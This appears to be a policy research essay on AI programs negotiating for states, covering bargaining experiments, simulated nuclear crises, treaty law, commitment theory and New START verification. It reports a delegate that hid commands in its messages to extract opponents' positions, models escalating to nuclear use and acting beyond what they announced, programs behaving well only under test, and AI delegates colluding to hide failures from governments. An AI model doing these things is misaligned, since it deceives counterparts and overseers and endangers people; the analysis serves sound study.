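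| Permitted threats | Which threats it may make, and whether the state would carry them out | The state has to act on a threat it never intended or admit to bluffing |
| When to ask | Which events stop the talks until an official replies | The program improvises when circumstances change |

Suppose state A tells its program to win at least 60 per cent of the catch around some disputed islands, and to reach a deal before the fishing season opens. State B offers 70 per cent, provided that its coastguard can license and inspect every boat. The program accepts because the offer exceeds the target and arrives in time. A's officials had not told it to refuse such a condition, because none of them would have considered accepting one. A has now let B police waters that A claims as its own, and B can cite the arrangement as evidence that A recognises B's control of the islands.

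A could have prevented this by forbidding every concession that the mandate did not list. But that would block good trades that nobody had foreseen, which are a large part of the reason to use a language model. A better rule might let the program discuss anything but require A's approval before it accepts terms outside the list. B may then notice the pause while the program waits for approval, and realise that it has raised something important. A could avoid revealing this by having the program pause at fixed times, whether or not it needs approval.

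### How language models bargain

Vaccaro and colleagues' competition at MIT shows how much instructions matter. Its 253 entrants, from more than 50 countries, all wrote instructions for the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Each entrant's agent then negotiated with all the others over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer, in about 120,000 negotiations. The organisers measured what each agent won for itself, what the two sides gained together, how the other side rated the experience and how many turns the talks took.

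Another model scored each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm delegates reached more deals, which earned them more points overall in the tenancy and job talks, where the sides could trade one issue for another. But they got less from each deal they reached than colder delegates did. Dominant delegates got more from the deals they reached, although the two sides gained less between them. Whether a state should want a warm delegate therefore depends on how bad failure would be for it. If the alternative is war, it may be worth accepting slightly worse terms for a better chance of agreement. A state that is comfortable with things as they are has less reason to accept them.

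The delegate with the best combined results reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations, and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint gains and the 93rd for its own. Its instructions required it to rank its objectives, set an acceptable range and a walk-away point, consider what the other side wanted and compare several strategies before making an offer. They also told it to keep this analysis from its opponents. That was a sensible precaution, since the delegate that won the most for itself did so by hiding commands in its messages that made opponents reveal their positions.

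Without instructions about style, a model may be too accommodating. Michelle Vaccaro presented preliminary results from a separate experiment at a summit of the Program on Negotiation (2025), a research centre at Harvard Law School. Chatbots with no style instructions left people more satisfied than human negotiators did, but obtained worse terms. Instructing the chatbots to be both warm and dominant improved their terms and their counterparts' satisfaction.

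None of these bargainers faced the consequences of the agreement. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) continues the test after a deal is signed. Six invented countries bargain over tariffs and market shares over five simulated years. Software turns each deal into exact terms, rejects impossible ones and calculates how much the exporter can deliver. It then scores each country's economic health from its growth, unemployment, inflation, trade balance and success in meeting its trade targets.

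GPT-4o-mini, told to reason step by step, reached agreement 75 per cent of the time, but its countries met only 43.6 per cent of their trade targets and scored 57.1 for economic health. Some of its deals contained friendly language about market access that the software could not turn into specific terms. Others promised goods the exporter could not supply. A mandate should therefore require a program to check that both sides can deliver what they promise.

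Kong and colleagues built a second delegate on the same model that kept a profile of each opponent and reviewed what earlier deals had delivered. It reached agreement 85 per cent of the time and scored 68.8. They conclude that the agreement rate is a poor measure of a deal's value, but their results only partly support this, because both measures put the five delegates they tested in the same order. Their delegate also benefited from repeated practice against the same opponent, which a government negotiating a ceasefire does not get. Over 20 repetitions the delegate's score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that could not carry lessons forward levelled off at 65.2.

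Agreement rates were high in both experiments, but models almost never settled in Andric's simulated regulatory talks. How often models agree seems to depend heavily on the setting, so a government would have to test an AI delegate on talks that resemble its own.

The board game Diplomacy comes closer to international politics in one respect, because nothing binds players to their promises. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and negotiate in private. Meta's program Cicero plays at the level of strong human players by linking a language model to a separate planning program, as Mike Lewis of Meta explained at the Program on Negotiation's summit.

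Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label messages from human games of Diplomacy for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and reassuring. Players who used any of the eight during a game year tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlation was strongest for discussing specific moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). These correlations are weak, and a player who is already doing well may simply have more allies to talk to.

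When the researchers put language models into situations from the same games, the models used a different mix of tactics than the human players did. Further training on human messages brought the models' tactics closer to those of the human players. Diplomats might find a model trained this way easier to deal with, but the correlations do not show that it would win better terms.

### Models in simulated crises

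A delegate that can make threats has to judge when a threat will win a concession and when it will start a fight. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a simple version of the surprise-attack problem. In each round, two players chose at the same time whether to attack or hold back, and any attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking an opponent that held back, and worst by holding back against an attacker. Both did better if neither attacked than if both did.

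The models played 80 games in each of four versions. When they did not know how many rounds there would be, 65 per cent of games ended in war, nearly always in the first round. Adding a third player raised the share to 81.3 per cent. When Chupilkin told two players that there would be exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. Textbook theory predicts this. Nobody has a reason to hold back in the tenth round, so nobody can expect a reward for holding back in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

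In Chupilkin's experiment, letting two AI models exchange non-binding messages cut the share of wars to 42.5 per cent. In Fearon's model, such messages make no difference because each state hides how much it minds fighting. Chupilkin's players knew each other's preferences, so messages could help them coordinate on restraint. He ranked the outcomes for the players but did not give them numerical values, so nobody can calculate how many of the attacks were mistakes.

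*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulates a more realistic crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and separately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model that it was an accident.

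Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its already extreme choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time.

No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. That would be a serious fault in a negotiator, but the scenarios partly explain it. Some included a warning that backing down would cost a country its allies, and every game produced a winner and a loser. Only models took part, so the results do not show whether human players would have conceded more.

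Deadlines again made a large difference. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and it lost all four of those it played against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six of eight. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, the result fits Chupilkin's, and a government should test a delegate with and without a deadline before writing a deadline into its mandate.

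At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had announced. A list of permitted threats therefore needs a rule on whether the program may mislead the other side about what the state will do.

Earlier studies found similar problems in models that are now out of date. In two 2024 studies that Payne cites, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found models more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three chose some civilian targets, but LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The exact rates matter little now, but the wide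 differences between models have persisted, so a government cannot assume that one model's record applies to another.

A simulation has no real victims, and a model may treat it as a game to win. Chupilkin even told his models that they were playing a strategic game. Models may also imitate the thrillers and strategy books in their training text. Payne's figures therefore don't estimate how often the same models would recommend nuclear strikes in a real crisis.

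Comparisons within a simulation are more useful. If researchers change only the deadline and the model chooses more violent actions, the deadline affects its behavior, at least for that model in that setting. Simulations can also show that a model is unfit to negotiate for a government, for example if it uses nuclear weapons in every exercise with a deadline, but a clean record would not prove that it is fit.

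### Who can bind a state

A program can accept terms without binding its government, because a treaty needs the consent of someone authorized to give it. The main rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). The United States has never ratified the convention, but it accepts many of the rules as customary law.

Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can commit their countries because of their office. Other representatives normally need full powers, a document in which the government names who may negotiate, adopt a text or consent to a treaty. States can waive this document if they clearly intend to treat someone as a representative. But the article refers throughout to a "person", and its drafters in the 1960s had humans in mind. The safest reading is that a program may negotiate a text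 but a human must sign it.

If a program announced its government's consent anyway, the announcement would have no legal effect under Article 8 unless the state later confirmed it. A state might confirm it by starting to use its rights under the deal. Two governments could also sign an ordinary treaty promising to accept whatever their programs agreed within certain limits. Their ministers would then have consented to the procedure in advance, much as states do when they accept arbitration.

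Under Article 47 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot escape a treaty because its representative exceeded a specific restriction on their authority to consent, unless it told the other side about the restriction beforehand. If states came to treat programs as authorised representatives, the same rule could apply to the limits in a program's mandate. Disclosing those limits would reveal the state's reservation value, the worst deal it would accept. A government can avoid this problem by announcing instead that nothing the program accepts is binding until a minister signs.

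After a minister has signed, the state can challenge the treaty only on narrow grounds. One is error, under Article 48, which must concern a fact or situation that the state assumed to exist and that was an essential basis of its consent. If a program misplaced a river and the minister accepted a border because of that mistake, the state might have a case. State A would have no case in the fishing example, because it knew the facts and misjudged the bargain.

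A state cannot use an error to escape an agreement if it contributed to the error or had reason to suspect one. In 1962 the International Court of Justice refused to let Thailand disown a map that placed the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia. Thai officials had received the map in 1908 and not objected for decades. A government that knew language models make mistakes, and signed a model's text without checking it, would probably struggle to disown it for a similar reason.

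Article 49 covers fraud by another negotiating state. Forged satellite images could count whether they deceived the minister directly or misled a program whose analysis the minister trusted. Instructions hidden in a document to influence the program might count too, but the victim would have to prove who put them there. Diplomats routinely bluff about their limits, so a court would probably not treat a bluff as fraud.

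Under Article 51, the first of the convention's two rules on coercion, a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by threatening its representative personally. The usual example is Emil Hácha, the Czechoslovak president whom German leaders threatened in Berlin in March 1939 until he signed his country over to German "protection". Nobody can frighten a program this way, but the official who signs is as vulnerable as before.

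Article 52 concerns pressure on the state as a whole. It voids any treaty obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter, whether people or programs did the bargaining. A government therefore has a legal reason to restrict the threats in its program's mandate, since a treaty won by threatening an unlawful attack would be void.

### Keeping humans in control

Governments may want more human control than treaty law requires. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that nobody should launch a major military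 operation without human involvement.

China's account was more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi urged the two countries to guard against the security risks of AI and always keep it under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement Bessent described would work.

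In November 2024 the White House announced that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's official summary echoed this, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Officials might use such a channel to disown a threat that a program made without its government's authorisation.

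None of these statements mentions negotiation. A program that bargained over tariffs would not conflict with the agreement Bessent described, but one that could threaten an air strike or promise to withdraw troops might. Much depends on what "involved" means, since the word could describe a minister who approves a mandate in advance or one who reads every clause before signing. If approving the mandate is enough, a program could promise a troop withdrawal before any official had seen the terms. If the minister must read every clause first, the other side could not be sure that the minister would honour what the program had accepted.

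## Making a software negotiator's commitments believable

If officials can always overrule their negotiating program, the other side has little reason to believe the program's promises or refusals. Suppose state B's program rejects any offer below 40 per cent of a province, but B's officials could settle for less at any time. State A will offer less and wait for the officials to give in.

### The advantage of being unable to concede

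In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. In his example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes a legally enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000 for it. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But the seller could undo this by paying the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet.

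A delegate can have the same effect if the opponent can see its instructions and nobody can change them in time. Schelling mentions American officials who negotiate within limits set by a law, when Congress will clearly not meet again soon enough to amend it. A government might hope that a program with fixed limits would be just as hard to push into concessions beyond them.

Michael Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether instructions can bind a delegate when the other side cannot see them, and concluded that in the standard case they cannot. An example adapted from Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, shows why. A can propose one of two treaties. The first is worth 2 to A and 1 to B, the second is worth 1 to A and 2 to B, and both states get nothing if B refuses. B would rather accept either treaty than get nothing, so A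 proposes the first. B therefore sends a program with orders to refuse the first treaty. What happens next depends on what A knows:

- **A can see the orders and B cannot change them.** A proposes the second treaty.
- **A cannot see the orders.** Either treaty is possible, depending on what A guesses.
- **B can change the orders after hearing the proposal.** A proposes the first treaty, because it knows that B will then tell the program to accept.

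So the other side has to see the instructions and know that nobody has secretly changed them. There are exceptions. Katz notes that terms written for another purpose, such as sharing risk between a principal and its agent, can also bind the agent. *Unobserved Delegation* describes cases where hidden delegation still helps, depending partly on whether the situation repeats and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation. Gerratana and Koçkesen find that B's orders to its delegate can hold even if B is free to change them, as long as B cannot see which treaty A proposed. B may then refuse its delegate's request for new orders because it cannot tell whether agreeing would help. But few governments would choose not to see the other side's offers in talks about war.

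### Programs that read each other's code

A program can read another program's code, so a software negotiator's instructions can be visible in a way that a human envoy's cannot. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this could change the outcome of an arms race. The table gives the value of each outcome to A, then to B.

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
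| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state does better by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm and get 1.

Now suppose each government submits a program that reads the other's code before deciding whether to arm. One such program chooses restraint if the other code is identical to its own, and arms otherwise. If both governments submit this program, both get 3. If A submits anything else, B's program arms and A gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by switching to a different program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

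Mutual arming also remains an equilibrium. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player more than its opponent could limit it to. Readable code therefore makes restraint possible, but the governments still have to agree on which program to submit.

Requiring identical code also makes the arrangement fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs will not cooperate if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Researchers have found two ways around this. In one, a program chooses restraint for its country in a small random share of cases, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. The random cases keep the two programs from simulating each other forever.

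In the other, a program searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will show restraint, and arms if it finds none. When two such programs meet, each will restrain its state only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows how both can find a proof despite this circularity. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then it can prove the statement. A proof that both programs will show restraint would cause them to do so, so they will find one if they can search far enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) confirmed this with a computer proof checker in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

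Proofs of this kind work for short programs with written rules, but not yet for language models. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that it may be impractical to make negotiators reveal their strategies or source code. Revealing code that contained a state's reservation value would also reveal that value. A government could instead keep its language model private and publish a small fixed program that blocks any order to exceed an agreed arms limit. The rival would then need to inspect only that program.

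Governments may also not want their delegates to understand each other too well. Duclaux and colleagues study cooperation between programs mainly as a danger, because AI systems that can read each other might collude against their human supervisors. For example, two delegates could agree to hide a failed negotiation from both governments.

### When the code on display is false

A state might display the agreed code while running a program that arms. Let q be the chance that the rival fails to notice and shows restraint, which gives the cheating state a payoff of 4. Otherwise the rival arms, and the cheating state gets 1. On average, cheating yields 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q. Honesty yields 3, so restraint holds only if q is at most 2/3.

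This limit seems generous because a state that cheats successfully gains only one point more than an honest one. If secretly arming brought lasting military dominance worth 10 points, the expected payoff from cheating would be 1 + 9q, and restraint would hold only if q were at most 2/9. States therefore need much more reliable inspection when one successful deception could decide the contest.

Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if each side can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, the only pure equilibria are those of the original game. In the arms race, both states then arm. In the researchers' experiments on a game with the same structure, cooperation was more common when programs could learn more about each other. Testing a program reveals only part of what it might do, because a program that can recognise a test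 may behave well only during the test.

Genuine code does not solve the problem if the government can switch off, replace or bypass the program. The government could let inspectors check the program in the morning and install another at night, or leave the approved program running and order new missiles by telephone. Any such evasion raises q unless the rival can detect it in time. The rival therefore has to know who controls the computer and the weapons, even if it can verify technically which code is running.

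A government could make its promise more believable by giving up the power to stop the program, but this would conflict with the human control that Xi called for in Shenzhen. As a compromise, either government could stop its program at any time, but this would alert the other government and release it from the agreement. A government that stopped its program in order to arm would then gain at most 1 in the arms race, as long as its rival could respond before falling behind.

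### Commitments that collide

Even when both sides can make believable commitments, they may commit to incompatible terms. In the province example from the first section, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B. Suppose A's program commits to demanding 0.7 for A, while B's commits to demanding 0.45 for B. Either demand alone would be acceptable to the other side, since A's leaves B with 0.3 and B's leaves A with 0.55. But the two demands add up to 1.15, so the states fight.

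Schelling saw a danger in negotiating by letter, because each side might sign a final offer before the other's arrived. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes a modern version in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. Since each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may commit before they learn that their demands conflict. Each side also has a reason to hurry, because whoever commits first can leave the other to choose between giving way and fighting.

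In the arms race, both states can aim for mutual restraint, but when they are dividing territory, each would prefer a program that favours itself. A compromise may not attract a government that expects its rival to back down. If both governments expect to win a standoff, Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), no single settlement can seem better to both than what they expect without it.

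A safe Pareto improvement avoids this dispute by changing the consequences of a clash without changing how the delegates bargain. It leaves neither side worse off, whatever would otherwise have happened. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that want the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative, who can either demand the desert with an army or let the other country have it.

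| What the representatives do | Value to each country |
|---|---|
| Both demand the desert with armies | −3 each (war) |
| One demands it and the other yields | 2 and 0 |
| Both yield | 1 each |

The countries agree to send their representatives without armies, but to reward them as if a clash of demands were still worth −3. The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, they do not start a war because they are unarmed, and that outcome is actually worth 1 to each country.

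In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, so the original arrangement leads to war in one case in 16. Each country's average payoff is 0.75 under that arrangement and 1 under the new instructions. The countries do not need to know these odds to benefit, because each possible outcome is at least as good as the one it replaces.

This result assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country's instructions must also apply only if the other gives matching ones, because if Aliceland disarmed alone, Bobbesia could invade, which would be worth 5 to Bobbesia and −5 to Aliceland. The representatives also must not act on the knowledge that a clash is now harmless, since they would then have less reason to yield. For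 software, this means giving the delegate a goal that differs from its government's real one and ensuring it keeps that goal.

Payments can make such improvements possible in more disputes. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples, each side originally loses 9 in a clash. The two sides agree on payments and joint actions that reduce this loss to 2 and raise the loser's payoff in a standoff from 1 to 3, while the winner still gets 5. In the researchers' randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements considerably more common and more valuable. Governments could pay with aid or trade concessions, though they would have to trust each other to deliver them.

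The programs could also keep their original demands and renegotiate only after a clash, as *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) suggests. In the province dispute, they could guarantee each side at least what it would get by conceding, which is 0.55 for A and 0.3 for B. That leaves 0.15 to divide. But A would then get at least 0.55 in a clash whatever it demanded, so it might demand 0.74 rather than 0.7, which would cut B's guarantee to 0.26.

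The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects parties to join such a scheme only if it does not encourage higher demands. One test is whether A's program demands the same amount as it would if B had refused to take part. B may be able to check this by reading the rules of a short program, but checking it in a language model would be hard. The parties might also prefer different safe improvements, which would bring back the original bargaining problem. The group lists both the incentives to join and the choice between schemes as topics for further research.

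*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe improvements based on commitments that the parties can verify afterwards. Such commitments would require less inspection in advance, but they would deter cheating only if a penalty could still hurt the cheater once the parties had checked.

### Revealing secrets only to a bound program

Believable commitments could also help when one side has private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an earlier model in which A does not know whether B's army is strong or weak. If A thinks B is probably weak, it offers terms that only a weak B would accept, and war follows if B is strong. B could prevent this by letting A's inspectors examine its army, but they would also discover a weak point that A could attack. Without the inspection, A would not try to attack the weak point, because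 it is equally likely to be in either of two places and A would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. So B may keep its strength secret and accept the risk of war.

B could make the disclosure conditional by using a program that reveals B's strength and weak point only to an agreed program on A's side, one that offers terms matching B's true strength and never attacks the weak point. If A submitted any other program, B's would reveal nothing and switch to a response chosen to deny A any gain. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that each side prefers to being punished in this way, including every efficient one, even in settings where the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem rules out efficient bargaining.

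The theorem does not apply here because DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that a state can withhold information but cannot falsify it. In practice, B's program would need evidence of B's strength that A could authenticate, since a file supplied by B's own generals might be a bluff. DiGiovanni and Clifton also assume that both sides can read each other's commitments and cannot back out of their own. They describe the result as an upper limit on cooperation and say that current systems lack these abilities.

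A's government must also be unable to use what its program learns. If A's generals could copy the location of the weak point, the program's commitment not to attack it would give B little protection. B would therefore want the program to run on a machine that released only the agreed terms and then erased the evidence.

### A machine that enforces the peace

The forum post *Freeing Thucydides* extends these ideas to the whole contest between great powers. Its title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the risk of war between a rising power and a declining one. The post makes the following argument:

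1. War and military competition are costly, so rival powers could almost always find a settlement that both preferred.
2. They fail to reach one because they cannot bind themselves and because they hide information.
3. An enforcer that could punish breaches and safely receive secrets would solve both problems, as a state does for its citizens. Governments have built such enforcers before, as when the American states federated.
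4. An AI with control of weapons could follow fixed rules indefinitely and give stronger guarantees of this than any human institution can.
5. Advanced AI systems could design such an enforcer and check it, for example by training it jointly or by inspecting each other's internal numbers.
6. Leaders would accept it because they would already rely on AI to run their armies and economies, and because it would only have to be better than war or defeat.

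If all six premises hold, the powers could stop competing. The post also expects small agreements to lead to more comprehensive ones.

The first two premises largely follow Fearon and Powell, but the fourth and fifth are much less certain. The post acknowledges that inspecting a model's numbers does not show how it will behave, and that one side could secretly sabotage a jointly trained system. It argues that the powers need only enough verification to make the deal better than the alternative. But if a hidden flaw gave one side control of the enforcer, that side would also control the other's weapons, so the powers might tolerate only a very small risk of sabotage.

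Rapid AI progress creates another difficulty, because it could speed up the shifts in power that Powell blames for wars, while the powers might need years to build and test an enforcer they both trusted. According to the post, one side might gain a decisive advantage first, but higher stakes would also put more pressure on everyone to negotiate. A commenter replied that the same stakes could make uncertainty intolerable and lead to war. Even with an agreement, the powers would have to hand over their weapons in small steps, because a state that gave up too many too soon would be exposed before the enforcer could protect it.

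If the scheme worked, its permanence could become the main danger. The settlement would reflect the balance of power on the day the states made it, and no outside rival could later force a change. According to the post, if the AI systems were loyal to leaders rather than countries, those leaders could take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent. The enforcer's promise is believable because nobody can alter its rules, but that also means nobody could correct a mistake. If the governments could amend the settlement only together, they could make corrections without either one being able to escape alone. This would not protect citizens or smaller countries from a bad bargain between the great powers.

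### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a more limited arrangement, in which each state would keep its own AI agents. These agents would generally obey the state's orders but refuse any that broke a particular treaty. If a treaty capped missiles at 100, an agent managing production would refuse to schedule the 101st. No shared machine would control anyone's weapons, but each state would depend on its rival's agents to refuse orders that break the treaty.

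Before carrying out an order, an agent would look for treaty clauses that the order might breach and consider how to interpret them. If the text was unclear, it could consult other legal sources or a tribunal's rulings. It would then estimate the risk of a breach and refuse the order if that risk was higher than the treaty allowed.

*Treaty-Following AI* argues that agents without such limits would make treaties harder to trust. An agent might break a treaty because it judged that its government would benefit, and the other side could not tell whether anyone had ordered it to. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, but an obedient agent might do neither. In research the article cites, machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

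The evidence that AI could interpret a treaty well enough is mixed. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock international court case for law students. The arguments received average to superior scores, though the judges found their legal analysis weak. In a test by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models correctly described how to identify customary international law but did not follow that method. Newer models may be better at legal reasoning, but a convincing explanation would not prove that an agent reached its decision the way it described.

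A state could also evade the treaty by giving the order to a human or to an agent in another ministry. The treaty would have to list the agents it covered, and the other side would need to know that those agents kept the agreed instructions. The same calculation applies as in the arms race, since hidden agents raise the chance that cheating goes unnoticed. The commitment would be worth more if states relied so heavily on AI agents that they could not easily arm without them.

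Treaty-following agents would provide a weaker guarantee than the machine in *Freeing Thucydides*, but mistakes would be easier to correct because each government could still withdraw its agents or renegotiate the treaty. The agents' reliability would depend heavily on how precisely the treaty was worded. An agent can check an order against a cap of 100 missiles if the treaty defines what counts as a missile, but it would have to guess what the two governments meant by a promise to avoid "provocative deployments".

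## Writing limits that can be checked

Even with a limit as precise as a cap of 100 missiles, the two governments have to agree whether to count a missile that is in a silo, in a warehouse, in pieces on a train or half built in a factory. Each also needs a way to check whether the other is keeping to the cap.

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011 to 2026, shows how negotiators can solve these problems. Its negotiators defined each item the treaty limited and required both governments to declare what they owned and report changes. They also gave each side ways to observe the other and a place to raise questions.

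### From a promise to a limit

New START set three limits, which both countries had seven years to meet:

- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not

The official analysis in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) explains that the third limit was meant to prevent a sudden breakout. Without it, a country could have stored hundreds of spare launchers and deployed them all at once.

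A missile counted as deployed while it was in a launcher. If a crew took it out for maintenance, both missile and launcher became non-deployed, and the government had five days to report the change. A new missile came under the treaty when it left the factory, a new silo when workers first installed and closed its door, and a new bomber when it first emerged from the assembly building. A satellite might detect each of these events, but not a decision to start production.

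Warheads were harder to count. Under the START treaty of 1991, every missile of a given type counted as carrying a fixed number, even if it carried fewer. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, but it counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry many more. Neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so an actual count would have been zero, and the negotiators settled on one as a compromise. The rule was easy to check but left out many weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* puts the number available for American bombers at up to 800.

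Within 45 days of New START taking effect, each government had to give the other a list of its forces and where they were. Each missile and bomber also had its own identifying number, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Inspectors could therefore find a violation by visiting one base and comparing its forces with the list, without counting the whole arsenal. An undeclared missile was a breach even if the country's total was below the cap.

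Each government then had to keep its list up to date. It gave 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left a factory, so that the other side could watch for it by satellite. A non-deployed missile could spend no more than 30 days travelling between declared sites. Ordinary software can check such records by following each identifying number and flagging any missile that left a factory but never arrived, or that is listed in two places at once.

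To make observation possible, both countries promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them, though they could still use ordinary shelters at their bases. Each could also carry out 18 short-notice inspections a year. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) divides these into ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a site with deployed weapons, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. If the host said an object on the missile was not a warhead, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) notes that the negotiators even agreed to let inspectors bring flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape".

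Finally, either side could take a question to a joint commission. This was the weakest part of the system, because the commission could discuss a problem but not impose an answer. If one country deployed a new kind of weapon and said the treaty did not cover it, that country had to try to resolve the disagreement but could keep the weapon in service in the meantime.

### How much cheating matters

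No inspection system could find every breach of rules this detailed. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, proposed a more modest standard in 1988 while defending a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He argued that verification is effective if a state can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it. Fetter (1998) used the same standard in a study of deep nuclear cuts. According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has judged past treaties in much the same way.

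Whether a violation is significant depends on the limit. Ten extra missiles would make little difference to a country that already had 700, but they could be decisive against a rival that had given up all its own. A ban therefore usually needs closer monitoring than a high cap. In 2024, for example, the United States judged that Russia may have exceeded New START's warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. That would have breached the treaty but hardly changed the balance of power.

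The time available to detect a change also varies. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load stored weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks, while putting extra warheads on its submarines would take many months. A monthly satellite photograph might catch the change to the submarines in time, but not the change to the bombers.

### The odds of finding a violation

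Suppose a country has 200 missile silos, 10 of which break the rules, and inspectors visit 18 different silos at random. The chance that the first silo is clean is 190/200. If it is, the chance that the second is also clean is 189/199, and so on down to 173/183 for the eighteenth. Multiplying these fractions gives a 38 per cent chance that the inspectors find nothing, and so a 62 per cent chance that they find at least one violation.

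The table shows how this chance changes with the number of violations and inspections.

| Silos that break the rules | 10 inspections | 18 inspections | 36 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| 5 | 23% | 38% | 63% |
| 10 | 41% | 62% | 87% |
| 20 | 66% | 86% | 98% |

Random inspections are good at finding widespread cheating but poor at finding a single violation. This suits Nitze's standard, since widespread cheating is usually more dangerous. But raising the chance of detection from 62 to 95 per cent would take 51 inspections instead of 18.

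Inspectors don't have to catch every cheat to deter cheating. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* reports that Edward Warner, who represented the defence secretary in the New START talks, told the Senate in 2010 that each side would know the other could uncover discrepancies. In the earlier arms race between A and B, honesty was the better choice as long as the chance of cheating unnoticed was at most 2/3. With 18 inspections, that chance is 0.38, which is low enough. But if successful cheating brought dominance worth 10 points, the limit would be 2/9, and A would need 28 inspections to get below it.

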